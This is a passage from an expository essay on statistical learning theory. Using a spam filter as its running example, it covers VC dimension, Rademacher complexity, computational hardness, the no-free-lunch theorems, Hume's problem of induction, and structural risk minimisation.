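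The equivalence is specific to binary classification and a few similar settings, such as regression with the absolute or squared loss. It fails for classification with many labels. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) constructs classes with infinitely many labels that some ERM learners learn and others do not, although the learners differ only in how they choose among hypotheses that minimise the training error. With two labels, every ERM learner succeeds if any learner does.

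### One parameter and infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension of a class can differ from its number of adjustable parameters. The two are equal in the examples so far: one for thresholds, two for intervals, and three for half-planes (two weights and a threshold). The standard example where they differ is a family of sine curves with a single parameter, the real number a. Each hypothesis labels x as 1 if sin(ax) is positive and as 0 otherwise, and the class has infinite VC dimension.

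For example, given any three labels for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, a suitable a is π times a sum that starts at 1 and adds 10 if the first label is 0, 100 if the second is 0 and 1,000 if the third is 0. For the labels 1, 0, 1, a = 101π, and the three values of ax are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The sine is positive just above an even multiple of π and negative just above an odd one, so the labels come out as 1, 0, 1. The same method works for any number of inputs of this kind, with one more digit in the sum for each.

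A single real number can hold unlimited information because it has infinitely many digits. The inputs do not have to be specially chosen. If they come from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 each possible labelling of the sample has a frequency a that fits it, however large the sample is. ERM over the sine curves would therefore reach zero training error, or come arbitrarily close to it, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss.

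Parameter counts can also overstate how rich a class is. Filters whose threshold is the sum of a million adjustable numbers still form a class with VC dimension 1. Richness depends on the labellings a class can produce, and these don't change when its members are written in a different notation. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to regard low VC dimension as a form of simplicity.

### Ten features in numbers

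Suppose a filter describes each message by 10 features, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. This class has d = 11. Setting the right-hand side of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality equal to δ and solving for ε gives the classical bound

> ε = √( (8/n) ln(4 G(2n)/δ) ).

With n = 10,000, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits G(20,000) to at most (2e × 10,000/11)^11, whose natural logarithm is about 94. For δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) adds 4.4, bringing the total to about 98. Multiplying this by 8/10,000 and taking the square root gives a gap of about 0.28, or 28 percentage points. If the best filter misclassifies 4 per cent of the training e-mails, the bound guarantees only that its risk is at most 32 per cent.

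The table compares this bound, in percentage points, with two bounds from the theory of finite lists. The first is based on the number of filters that a computer can represent with eleven 64-bit numbers. The second applies to a single filter chosen without looking at the data, such as one evaluated on a held-out test set.

| Examples | Classical VC bound | All 64-bit settings | One filter fixed in advance |
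| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 76 | 50 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 16 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

The crude method of counting computer settings gives a tighter guarantee than the VC bound at every sample size in the table. There are far fewer labellings than settings, about e^94 compared with e^488 for 10,000 examples. But the ghost-sample proof replaces Hoeffding's exponent of 2nε² with nε²/8, which makes the gap four times as wide for a list of the same length. Part of the loss comes from halving ε and part from comparing two noisy samples instead of one sample with a fixed risk. For this filter, the VC bound's only advantage is the theoretical one that it doesn't depend on the number format.

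Better proofs would narrow the gap. If the constant in the quantitative theorem were 1, the bound for 10,000 examples would be 3.7 points, but the theorem establishes only that some constant exists. The union bound still does not account for the overlap between nearly identical labellings.

Even with perfect constants, the bound would still be somewhat loose, because it has to hold for every distribution. The growth function counts labellings on the arrangement of inputs where the class can produce the most, and real mail may look nothing like that arrangement.

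### Using the actual inputs

The second half of the 1971 paper already addresses particular distributions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis take the logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on a random sample of size n, average it over samples from the given distribution, and divide by n. They prove that training errors converge uniformly to risks if and only if this quantity tends to zero as n grows. A user who does not know the distribution cannot check this condition.

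Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a class on the inputs that the user actually has. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and toss a fair coin for each of the n training inputs to give it a random label σ_i. Then find the hypothesis that agrees best with these random labels. The Rademacher complexity of H on the sample S is the average of this best agreement over all possible coin tosses:

> R_S(H) = E_σ[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

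A class with only one filter has complexity 0, because a fixed filter matches half the coin tosses on average. A class that shatters the sample has complexity 1. If the best filter for the coin tosses matches 52 per cent of them on average, the complexity is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04.

Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, gives the resulting bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

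> L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + R_S(H) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The user can in principle calculate every term on the right-hand side from the sample. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 4.1 percentage points. If the complexity of the ten-feature filters on the user's mail were 0.04, the total gap would be 8.1 points instead of 28.

An extreme case shows how much the inputs can matter. Suppose all mail comes from 20 templates, the 10,000 training messages include 500 copies of each, and H contains every possible filter. If there are infinitely many possible messages, H has infinite VC dimension, so no bound that holds for every distribution covers it. On this sample, however, a filter must give all 500 copies of a template the same label, so it matches the most coins by following the majority. On average the majority is ahead by only about 18 coins out of 500. The Rademacher complexity is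 therefore about 0.036, and the total gap is under 8 points. Learning is easy here because the mail is so repetitive, and the bound reflects this without the user having to know about the templates in advance.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the Rademacher bound. Bagnall and Stewart published an earlier formal proof in 2019 and used it to certify small neural networks, but it covered only finite classes.

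Mohri points out that calculating the complexity exactly means solving ERM problems, which are typically hard for a computer. This is because the hypothesis that agrees best with a set of coin tosses is also the one that makes the fewest errors on them.

### When nobody can find the minimum

Everything so far has assumed that ERM returns a filter with the lowest training error. If some linear filter makes no errors on the sample, efficient algorithms can find one. Otherwise, the user has to decide which errors to accept, and there are too many possibilities to try one by one. Even with 10 features, linear filters can label 10,000 messages in more than 10^33 different ways.

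No algorithm is likely to avoid this difficulty in general. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn linear classifiers on every distribution with an error noticeably below 50 per cent, even if the best linear classifier has an error rate that shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. The result also covers algorithms that may return any kind of classifier, so switching to a more flexible class does not help. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d, so the obstacle is computation time rather than a lack of data.

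Tiegel's proof constructs data for which a good classifier exists but is hard to find. The inputs lie in thin parallel layers along a secret direction, and the labels alternate from layer to layer. Anyone who knows the direction can write down a polynomial whose sign gives nearly all the labels. This polynomial is a linear classifier if products of the original features are also treated as features. Without the direction, an efficient algorithm cannot distinguish the data from Gaussian inputs with random labels. An efficient learner that did noticeably better than guessing could tell the two apart, and so could solve the lattice problems.

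Simpler inputs help only partly. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) study features with a standard Gaussian distribution and boundaries through the origin. They use a related cryptographic assumption, that noisy linear equations in modular arithmetic are hard to tell from random numbers, to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/(ln k)^(1/2+c) of the best classifier's error, for k features and any constant c > 0. This margin shrinks very slowly as k grows, so the result rules out even fairly modest accuracy in high dimensions. However, efficient algorithms can keep the error on such data within a constant multiple of the best classifier's error. If the constant were 5 and the best filter erred on 1 per cent of messages, the learned filter would err on at most 5 per cent.

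In practice, people usually minimise a substitute loss that is easier to minimise than the 0/1 loss. A linear filter calculates a score, the weighted sum minus the threshold, and predicts spam (+1) if the score is positive and legitimate (−1) if it is negative. The 0/1 loss depends only on the sign of the score, so a small change in the weights usually has no effect on it, and an algorithm can't use it to tell which way to adjust them. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is the true label. It falls steadily as the score moves in the right direction, until it reaches zero. It is also convex in the weights, so any local minimum an algorithm finds is a global minimum.

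The learning guarantee then applies to the hinge loss. With enough data and limits on the size of the weights and features, the learned filter has nearly the lowest expected hinge loss in the class. The hinge loss is never below the 0/1 loss, so a low expected hinge loss ensures a low error rate. But if the lowest expected hinge loss is high, the learned filter may make far more errors than the best filter in the class.

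Suppose the only feature is the number of suspicious words in a message minus the number of reassuring ones. In 99 per cent of mail, this difference is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate messages, in equal proportions. The remaining 1 per cent is half legitimate newsletters about fraud, with a difference of +200, and half spam padded with harmless text, with a difference of −200. A filter that marks positive differences as spam misclassifies only 1 per cent of messages. But with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0, its average hinge loss is 2.01, because each misclassified message has a loss of 201. A weight of −0.005 gives the lowest possible average, about 0.995, but misclassifies 99 per cent of messages. More data would make an algorithm that minimises hinge loss more likely to choose this second filter.

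A user who knows about such messages can repair this case by capping the difference at 5 in either direction. Minimising the hinge loss then selects the good filter. Huang and Juba, however, cite a proof that even with well-behaved Gaussian inputs, no convex, non-decreasing substitute loss can guarantee an error within a constant multiple of the best. The multiple has to grow at least in proportion to √ln(1/opt), where opt is the best filter's error rate. Minimising the hinge loss over all possible score functions would also minimise the error rate, but a finite sample gives no guarantee for a class that large.

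As with a list too long to search completely, the user still has an upper limit on the learned filter's risk but can't compare that risk with the best filter's. A training error of 40 per cent then does not show that the whole class does badly, because the algorithm may have missed a good filter. On data like Tiegel's, no efficient test can determine whether the class contains a good filter.

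## The class of all classifiers and the no-free-lunch theorems

A user who doesn't know whether a class contains a good filter could let H contain every possible filter, so that it includes the best one. But if no training message appears under both labels, every filter that labels the training messages correctly then has zero empirical risk, whatever it does with other messages. These include the filter that memorises the sample and a filter that gets every new message wrong. ERM could return any of them, so the predictions for new messages depend entirely on the rule for breaking ties.

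The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner succeeds on every problem, whether it is ERM with a better tie-breaking rule or something quite different.

### Every learner has a distribution on which it fails

The standard modern version is Theorem 5.1 in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. Take any learner A for binary classification and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a distribution D such that

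- some classifier f has a risk of zero under D, and
- with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of n examples, A returns a classifier with a risk of at least 1/8.

The condition on n is easy to meet. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the theorem covers every sample of fewer than about 550 billion e-mails.

To prove the theorem for n = 1,000, suppose that all mail consists of 2,000 possible messages, each equally likely. There are 2^2,000 ways to label them. Each labelling defines a distribution and is itself a classifier with zero risk under that distribution.

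If a separate fair coin toss determines each message's label, the labels of unseen messages are independent of the sample, so any prediction for an unseen message is wrong with probability one half. The sample contains at most 1,000 different messages, which leaves at least 1,000 unseen. Averaged over labellings and samples, the learner therefore errs on at least a quarter of all mail.

The coin tosses are only a way of calculating an average over the labellings. If the expected risk averages at least 1/4, it is at least 1/4 for some labelling, and that labelling gives the distribution D. The labelling may depend on the learner.

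It remains to turn an expected risk into a probability. Let p be the probability that the learner's risk is at least 1/8. The risk is at most 1 in that case and below 1/8 otherwise, so

> 1/4 ≤ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/8,

which gives p ≥ 1/7. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, provides a computer-checked version of the theorem.

The fractions 1/7 and 1/8 understate the problem. Some messages appear in the sample more than once, so about 61 per cent of the 2,000 stay unseen, and the average error is at least 30 per cent. *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, an online commentary on the textbook, notes that a larger set of messages makes the problem worse. With 10n equally likely messages, the learner sees at most a tenth of them, and its average error is at least 45 per cent. As the set grows, this figure approaches 50 per cent, the error rate of random guessing.

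If there are infinitely many possible inputs, the no-free-lunch theorem applies at every sample size, so the class of all classifiers is not PAC learnable, even in the realizable setting. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning extends this conclusion to every class with infinite VC dimension.

Sterkenburg proves a related result about ERM and noisy labels. All mail again comes from 2n equally likely messages that the class can label in every possible way. Each message's label now matches that of some reference filter with probability only two-thirds, so the reference filter has a risk of one third. ERM copies the label of every message that appears exactly once in the sample, including the wrong labels, so its risk exceeds the reference filter's by at least 1/48 with probability above 1/45. This holds even if ERM's tie-breaking rule happens to agree with the reference filter on all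 unseen messages. The construction works at every large sample size, so ERM fails even if the required number of examples is allowed to depend on the reference filter.

The distribution that defeats one learner can be easy for another. On the 2,000 messages, ERM would do well with any class that contains f and is not too large. Even if the class had 10^53 filters, the bound for filters that make no training errors guarantees that ERM with 1,000 examples would return a filter with a risk below 1/8 with a probability of about 95 per cent. But there are 10^602 possible labellings, and the user has to choose a class that contains the right one without knowing which it is.

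One objection to the theorem is that real inputs are rarely spread evenly over a huge set. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this precise with Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If the user knows that the entropy is small, that rules out the evenly spread distribution used in the proof, so the original theorem no longer holds. The mail from 20 templates in the previous section is an extreme case, because a large sample includes practically every template. But this objection requires the user to know something about the distribution in advance, which the theorem does not assume.

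### Averaging over all possible worlds

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and C. Schaffer published an earlier, broader version. Schaffer called it a conservation law for generalization performance, but it became known as "no free lunch", a name Wolpert credited to David Haussler.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the result with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings. Before each breakfast, the person predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are eight possible sequences of outcomes. There are 2^7 = 128 possible prediction algorithms, because an algorithm must fix a prediction for each of seven situations: one on the first morning, two on the second and four on the third.

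The table gives the number of wrong predictions for three of these algorithms, all of which predict T on the first morning.

| History | Always predict T | Predict the same as yesterday | Predict the opposite of yesterday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

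Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. The same is true of the other 125 algorithms, because each prediction is right in exactly half of the histories that are still possible. If all eight histories are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error rate of one half.

Classification works the same way. Suppose the user knows the correct labels of some possible messages, and every labelling of the rest is equally likely. Any filter then has an expected error of one half on those remaining messages. Wolpert and Schaffer also obtained this result for labels that the features do not fully determine. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average".

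Critics soon objected to averaging over all labellings, because treating them as equally likely amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides every label. The labels already seen then contain no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, which described this as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". On this view, it's no surprise that all learners do equally badly.

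Wolpert replied in 1996 that other weightings of the possible problems could favour any algorithm. Someone who claims the real weighting favours a particular algorithm has to show it. Wolpert also averaged over all possible weightings and again found that no algorithm comes out ahead.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are not persuaded, because the second average needs justification as much as the first. They also question why there should be any probability distribution over learning problems. Ordinary learning theory assumes one unknown distribution that generates the mail, but no further distribution from which that one is drawn. They think many critics should have asked Wolpert to defend the uniform average, instead of claiming that the real world is regular and then having to defend that claim.

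Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions, not as a belief about the world. An algorithm's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems that actually occur. Showing that some problems are more common than others does not show that a given algorithm does well on the common ones. This claim is much harder to dispute than the claim that all algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept something close to it, writing that for every rule that maps data to conclusions, there is a situation in which that rule does badly and another does well.

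### Failure without an average

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) compares success and failure without weighting the possible problems. A learner predicts each digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones before seeing it. It succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

After the learner's last mistake, its predictions match the rest of the sequence, so the digits up to that point determine the entire sequence. Finite strings of digits are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each learner therefore succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

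Every learner also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite prediction and succeeds only where the original fails. For every learner there is also a strictly better one, so learners in this setting are not all equivalent, and none is best. Given any countable list of additional sequences, a second learner can master all of them and everything the first one masters. It follows the first learner until a prediction is wrong, then follows a listed sequence that fits the digits so far, and returns to the first learner after the next mistake.

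A more lenient standard allows infinitely many mistakes as long as their share of all predictions tends to zero. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot proves that these sequences are still rare in a topological sense. If two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits, a player who wants the learner to fail can always make it fail, whatever the other adds.

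Belot's results show that rejecting Wolpert's average is not enough to make a universal learner possible. They do not apply directly to ERM, because the sequences do not have to be i.i.d. and there is no hypothesis class to compare the learner with.

### ERM with a class plugged in

Theorem 5.1 applies to any learner, including ERM over the 1,000 single-word filters. When ERM is trained on 10,000 e-mails, there is a distribution on which some classifier is perfect but ERM has a risk of at least 12.5 per cent with probability at least 1/7. ERM's guarantee still holds on this distribution, so with probability at least 95 per cent its risk is at most 4.6 percentage points above the best filter's.

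Both statements are true. Since 1/7 is more than 5 per cent, on some samples ERM must have a risk of at least 12.5 per cent and also be within 4.6 points of the best filter. The best of the 1,000 filters therefore has a risk of at least 7.9 per cent on this distribution, so the class doesn't contain the perfect classifier that exists for it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish two kinds of learning method. A data-only method turns a sample directly into a classifier, and the no-free-lunch theorems are about methods of this kind. A model-dependent method, such as ERM, also needs a hypothesis class, and choosing a particular class makes it a data-only method. The theorems then imply that this class is unsuitable for some distribution on which ERM with another class would succeed.

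Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this gives ERM a model-relative justification. ERM does about as well as possible with whatever class the user supplies, provided the class is not too rich for the amount of data. They argue that a general-purpose method can't offer more, because it has no information about which class suits the user's problem.

### ERM against its opposite

Anti-ERM, which returns the member of H with the most training errors, provides a test of this justification. Wolpert's equivalence claim implies that ERM is no better than anti-ERM. But according to learning theory, with 10,000 e-mails and the 1,000 filters, ERM's average risk is at most 1.9 percentage points above the best filter's, and anti-ERM's is at most 1.9 points below the worst filter's. If the best filter errs on 4 per cent of mail and the worst on 90 per cent, ERM errs on average on at most 5.9 per cent and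 anti-ERM on at least 88.1 per cent.

The two claims concern different kinds of error. Wolpert counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training sample (off-training-set error), whereas risk includes mistakes on all inputs.

For example, suppose there are four equally common messages, and the user has seen the labels of three. H contains two filters, one that marks everything as spam and one that marks nothing as spam. ERM follows the majority of the three labels, and anti-ERM follows the minority. Over all 16 possible labellings, each method gets the fourth message right exactly half the time. But if the test includes all four messages, the average error is 31 per cent for ERM and 69 per cent for anti-ERM, only because ERM does better on the three messages whose labels the user already knows.

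With more features, this difference almost disappears. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a result by Roos and colleagues for inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where all inputs are equally likely. With up to a million examples, expected risk and expected off-training-set error differ by less than about one in a million, because a new input is hardly ever one the learner has seen. For such problems, the choice of error measure cannot explain why the two methods tie under one theory and differ so much under the other.

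The explanation lies in the class. If anti-ERM has a lower expected risk than ERM, the two guarantees together imply that

> (risk of the worst filter) − 1.9 points < (risk of the best filter) + 1.9 points,

so the best and worst filters differ by less than about 3.7 points once rounding is taken into account. In other words, anti-ERM can win only if it makes little difference which filter the user picks.

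Under Wolpert's uniform average, nearly every problem is of this kind. If a coin toss decides the label of each of the 1.1 trillion possible inputs, any given filter is wrong on almost exactly half of them, and very probably none of the 1,000 filters has a risk more than three millionths away from one half. The class then contains no useful filter, so ERM and anti-ERM both return one that is essentially no better than guessing. The class contains a good filter for a few labellings, and on those ERM has a much lower risk than anti-ERM. Anti-ERM has a very slightly lower risk on a huge number of other labellings, which makes the two averages equal.

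Wolpert makes the same comparison with two scientists who choose among the same learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation and the other uses anti-cross-validation, which selects the algorithm with the worst results on held-out data. If problems are weighted by the size of the win, the second scientist does better on as many as the first. But Wolpert grants that it is difficult to produce an example in which the second scientist wins. That difficulty is to be expected if such wins require algorithms that are all about equally good. For a moderate number of algorithms, reversing the bound for forward-validation shows that anti-cross-validation does almost as badly as the worst of them.

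Wolpert also objects that such guarantees treat the true labelling as fixed and average over possible samples, although the user knows the sample and not the labelling. This is a version of the general objection to frequentist guarantees. He argues that even if one algorithm provably has lower risk than another for every labelling, it may not have lower off-training-set error, however few of the possible inputs the sample contains. He is right, because a tiny advantage in risk could come entirely from inputs in the sample, as in the example with four messages. But ERM's guarantee limits how far its risk exceeds that of the best filter in the class, and doesn't claim that ERM beats anti-ERM on every problem. This limit also holds on average under any weighting of the possible labellings, including Wolpert's.

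ERM's advantage also depends on the i.i.d. assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that using ERM means trusting that filters which did well on past data will do well on future data. This trust is provably sound for i.i.d. data. Without an assumption of this kind, the case against anti-ERM would need another basis.

### Where the class comes from

A critic can reply that all this only moves the problem. If ERM's justification depends on the class, what justifies the class?

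*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in which two classes of equal size lead to different predictions. A function f takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range. The user observes f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and wants to predict f(0). About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are evenly divided among the 19 possible values of f(0).

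Both classes use arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The first class contains the functions a₁x + a₀, and the second contains x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each has 361 members, one for each choice of a₁ and a₀. ERM with the first class returns f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0. With the second class, it returns a cubic that also fits all three observations but predicts f(0) = 9.

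Most people would find the second class contrived, and Ebtekar and colleagues did build it from the observations. The guarantee for finite lists does not cover a class built this way. But someone who had chosen the same class before seeing the observations would have had exactly the same guarantee as a user of the first class. We cannot tell from the size of a class whether it contains a good approximation to the truth.

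Someone may choose filters that react to words because such filters have worked before, but this appeal to past experience faces a difficulty that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Inferences from past to future seem to assume that nature is uniform. We cannot prove this assumption by logic, because an irregular future involves no contradiction. We also cannot support it from experience without circularity, because any argument from past to future regularity already relies on it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch theorems to the first half of Hume's argument, because the theorems show that mathematics alone cannot establish that a data-only method will do well.

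Some philosophers, among them Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, deny that all such inferences depend on one assumption. Each inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A spam filter depends on an assumption about which words are common in spam, and a medical test depends on different assumptions. This view fits the way people defend their conclusions in practice. It also fits ERM, where the user supplies a new hypothesis class for each problem.

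Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this doesn't defeat the sceptic. The belief about words in spam came from earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own, so the circle becomes an endless regress. They point out that the regress soon extends beyond machine learning, because people did not arrive at most of their background beliefs by running learning algorithms. This leaves Hume's original problem of induction, which the no-free-lunch theorems neither solve nor worsen. Sterkenburg places this position in a tradition of accepting that absolute justification is impossible and asking how to proceed rationally from the beliefs one already has. Two people who agree on a class can use the theory to settle whether ERM is a sensible way to choose from it, but if they disagree about the class, they have to argue about what spam is like.

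Seeking a more general answer, Ebtekar and colleagues first extend the counting argument to learning from past problems. If each problem reveals a complete function, every possible next function still fits the record equally well after any number of problems. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives a day if it answers that day's question correctly. If the initial population contains every function equally often, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on a new question on the fourth.

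The counting shows that experience does not logically exclude any next problem. But concluding that we learn nothing from experience also requires giving all continuations equal weight, as the equal initial population does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this assumption in Wolpert's case.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not believe that the real starting point was uniform either. They propose favouring predictors with short programs, which may draw on all the information the learner already has. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that no computer can carry out exactly. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. Wolpert objected that an earlier argument of this type, by Lattimore and Hutter, simply assumes a particular weighting of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues call their preference an inductive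 bias, so the disagreement is about whether this bias is better justified than others as the starting point.

### Whether value judgements must fill the gap

Some philosophers draw an ethical conclusion from the same results. They argue that if the data never determine which classifier to choose, the choice must depend partly on social and political values. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) examines two such arguments.

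Ravit Dotan argued in 2021 that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, accuracy cannot decide between hypotheses unless one makes assumptions about the problem. Other scientific virtues, such as simplicity, would then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy. Dotan concludes that non-epistemic values, which do not concern truth or knowledge, are natural candidates for filling the gap. Gabbrielle Johnson's 2024 argument starts from the general problem that evidence underdetermines theory, so researchers need further standards to choose between theories. Johnson argues that one cannot cleanly separate standards that serve the truth from those that reflect social and political values.

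Sterkenburg finds both arguments too quick. Dotan states the result in Wolpert's form, which depends on the uniform average, although the argument needs only the weaker point that learning requires assumptions. More importantly, a designer's beliefs about which classifiers are likely to be accurate for the problem are an epistemic reason to choose a class, even if nobody can trace them to an unquestionable foundation. And if Hume's argument shows that no assumption has such a foundation, social values cannot provide one either.

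Sterkenburg's main example is a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They designed it to detect a feature, such as a short stroke, in the same way across the whole image, which restricts the class of functions the network can represent. They chose this restriction because they believed that a feature that helps in one part of an image will probably help in another, and that a digit remains the same digit if it shifts slightly.

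But other choices had different reasons. The designers trained the network with squared error instead of the number of misclassified digits, because their training method needs a loss that changes smoothly. They also had to choose starting values for the weights, and other values might also have been good. Their images came from postcodes on mail passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and someone had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. Sterkenburg concludes that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable in practice, but that they supplement epistemic reasons rather than replace them. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values.

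The spam filter involves a similar choice. Under the 0/1 loss, losing a job offer in the spam folder counts as no worse than letting an advertisement through, and data cannot show whether that is right. Sterkenburg at first treats the choice of loss as part of stating the problem, before any learning begins, but concedes that the two stages are hard to separate when people design real systems.

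## Nested classes and the choice of how rich a class to use

Someone who has chosen a kind of filter must still decide how complex the filters may be. Decision trees, for example, classify a message through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains the word *lottery*. Each answer determines the next question, and every path ends in a label. A larger tree can give the same labels as a smaller one if its extra questions don't affect the result, so the trees with one, three and seven questions form nested classes, each containing the one before. As the trees grow, the approximation error can therefore only fall or stay the same, but the number of trees in the class rises, and so does the bound on the estimation error.

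### Where a middle class wins

With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 4,000 trees with one question and about 10^26 with seven. Each class is a finite list, so the formula for finite lists bounds how far ERM may fall short of the best tree in that class. The table uses 10,000 e-mails and δ = 0.05. The risks of the best trees are invented for the example, and all figures except the number of questions are percentages or percentage points.

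| Questions | Risk of the best tree | How far ERM may fall short | Guaranteed limit on ERM's risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | 4.9 | 34.9 |
| 3 | 18 | 7.6 | 25.6 |
| 7 | 10 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| 15 | 8 | 16.4 | 24.4 |
| 31 | 7 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
| 63 | 6.5 | 33.6 | 40.1 |

Trees with seven questions have the best guarantee. Smaller trees are too crude for this mail, and beyond seven questions the bound on the estimation error rises faster than the approximation error falls. Textbooks call this the bias-complexity trade-off. The best size depends on the amount of data. Three questions would give the lowest limit on the error with 1,000 e-mails, and fifteen would give the lowest with 100,000.

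A user cannot fill in the second column of this table, because it depends on the unknown distribution. The user can compute the training errors, but these never rise as the class grows, so choosing the class with the lowest training error would mean choosing the largest class or one that ties with it.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed a remedy in 1974, structural risk minimisation (SRM), which uses the same sample to choose both the class and the hypothesis. Before seeing the data, the user lists the classes H_1, H_2 and so on, and gives each a weight w_k, with weights that add up to at most 1. Class k then gets a share w_k δ of the total failure probability. For a finite class, the uniform gap becomes

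> ε_k = √( ln(2|H_k| / (w_k δ)) / (2n) ).

By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every hypothesis in every class differs from its training error by at most the gap for its class. SRM adds this gap as a penalty to each hypothesis's training error and returns the hypothesis with the lowest sum.

Suppose the user gives the six classes of trees equal weights of 1/6, and the training errors come out as follows.

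| Questions | Lowest training error | Penalty | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.8 | 2.6 | 32.4 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 3.9 | 21.5 |
| 7 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 15.0 |
| 15 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| 31 | 5.0 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| 63 | 2.6 | 16.8 | 19.4 |

SRM returns the tree with seven questions, whose risk is guaranteed to be at most 15 per cent. ERM over the largest class would return the tree with 63 questions, for which the guaranteed upper bound is 19.4 per cent.

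The argument that justified ERM also gives SRM a guarantee in advance. Write ĥ for the tree SRM returns, g for any other tree, and pen for the penalty. If all the gaps hold,

> L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + pen(ĥ) ≤ L_S(g) + pen(g) ≤ L(g) + 2 pen(g).

If g is the best tree with seven questions, the right-hand side is 21.4 per cent. A user who had known from the start that seven was the right number would have had a guarantee of 21.3 per cent, so not knowing weakens the guarantee by only 0.1 percentage points. Sterkenburg calls this an oracle bound because the user does not know which g makes the right-hand side smallest. With plenty of data, the user could also run ERM in each class and choose among the results by validation.

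### A sample size that depends on the target

Some sequences of nested classes have no largest class. Suppose, for example, that a filter marks a message as spam if a polynomial in the message's share of capitals is positive. A polynomial of degree k changes sign at most k times, and the filters of degree up to k have VC dimension k + 1. The class of all polynomial filters has infinite VC dimension, so ERM does not learn it.

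SRM still works, although the weights can no longer be equal, because infinitely many equal shares would add up to more than δ. One possible choice is w_k = 6/(π²k²), which sums to exactly 1. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for degree k is then

> √( (k + 1 + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

For degree 100, the weight adds only 9.7 to the VC dimension of 101.

But the guarantee is weaker than PAC learnability. A class is nonuniformly learnable if, for every h in H, every distribution D and every n of at least m(ε, δ, h),

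> P[ L(A(S)) ≤ L(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The required sample size still does not depend on the distribution, but it now depends on the hypothesis h we compare the learner with. With the weights above and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 33 times as many e-mails to match a polynomial of degree 300 to within ε as to match one of degree 3. A user who does not know which degree suits the mail cannot tell in advance how many e-mails to collect. The certificate after training is unaffected, because the user then knows which class the filter came from.

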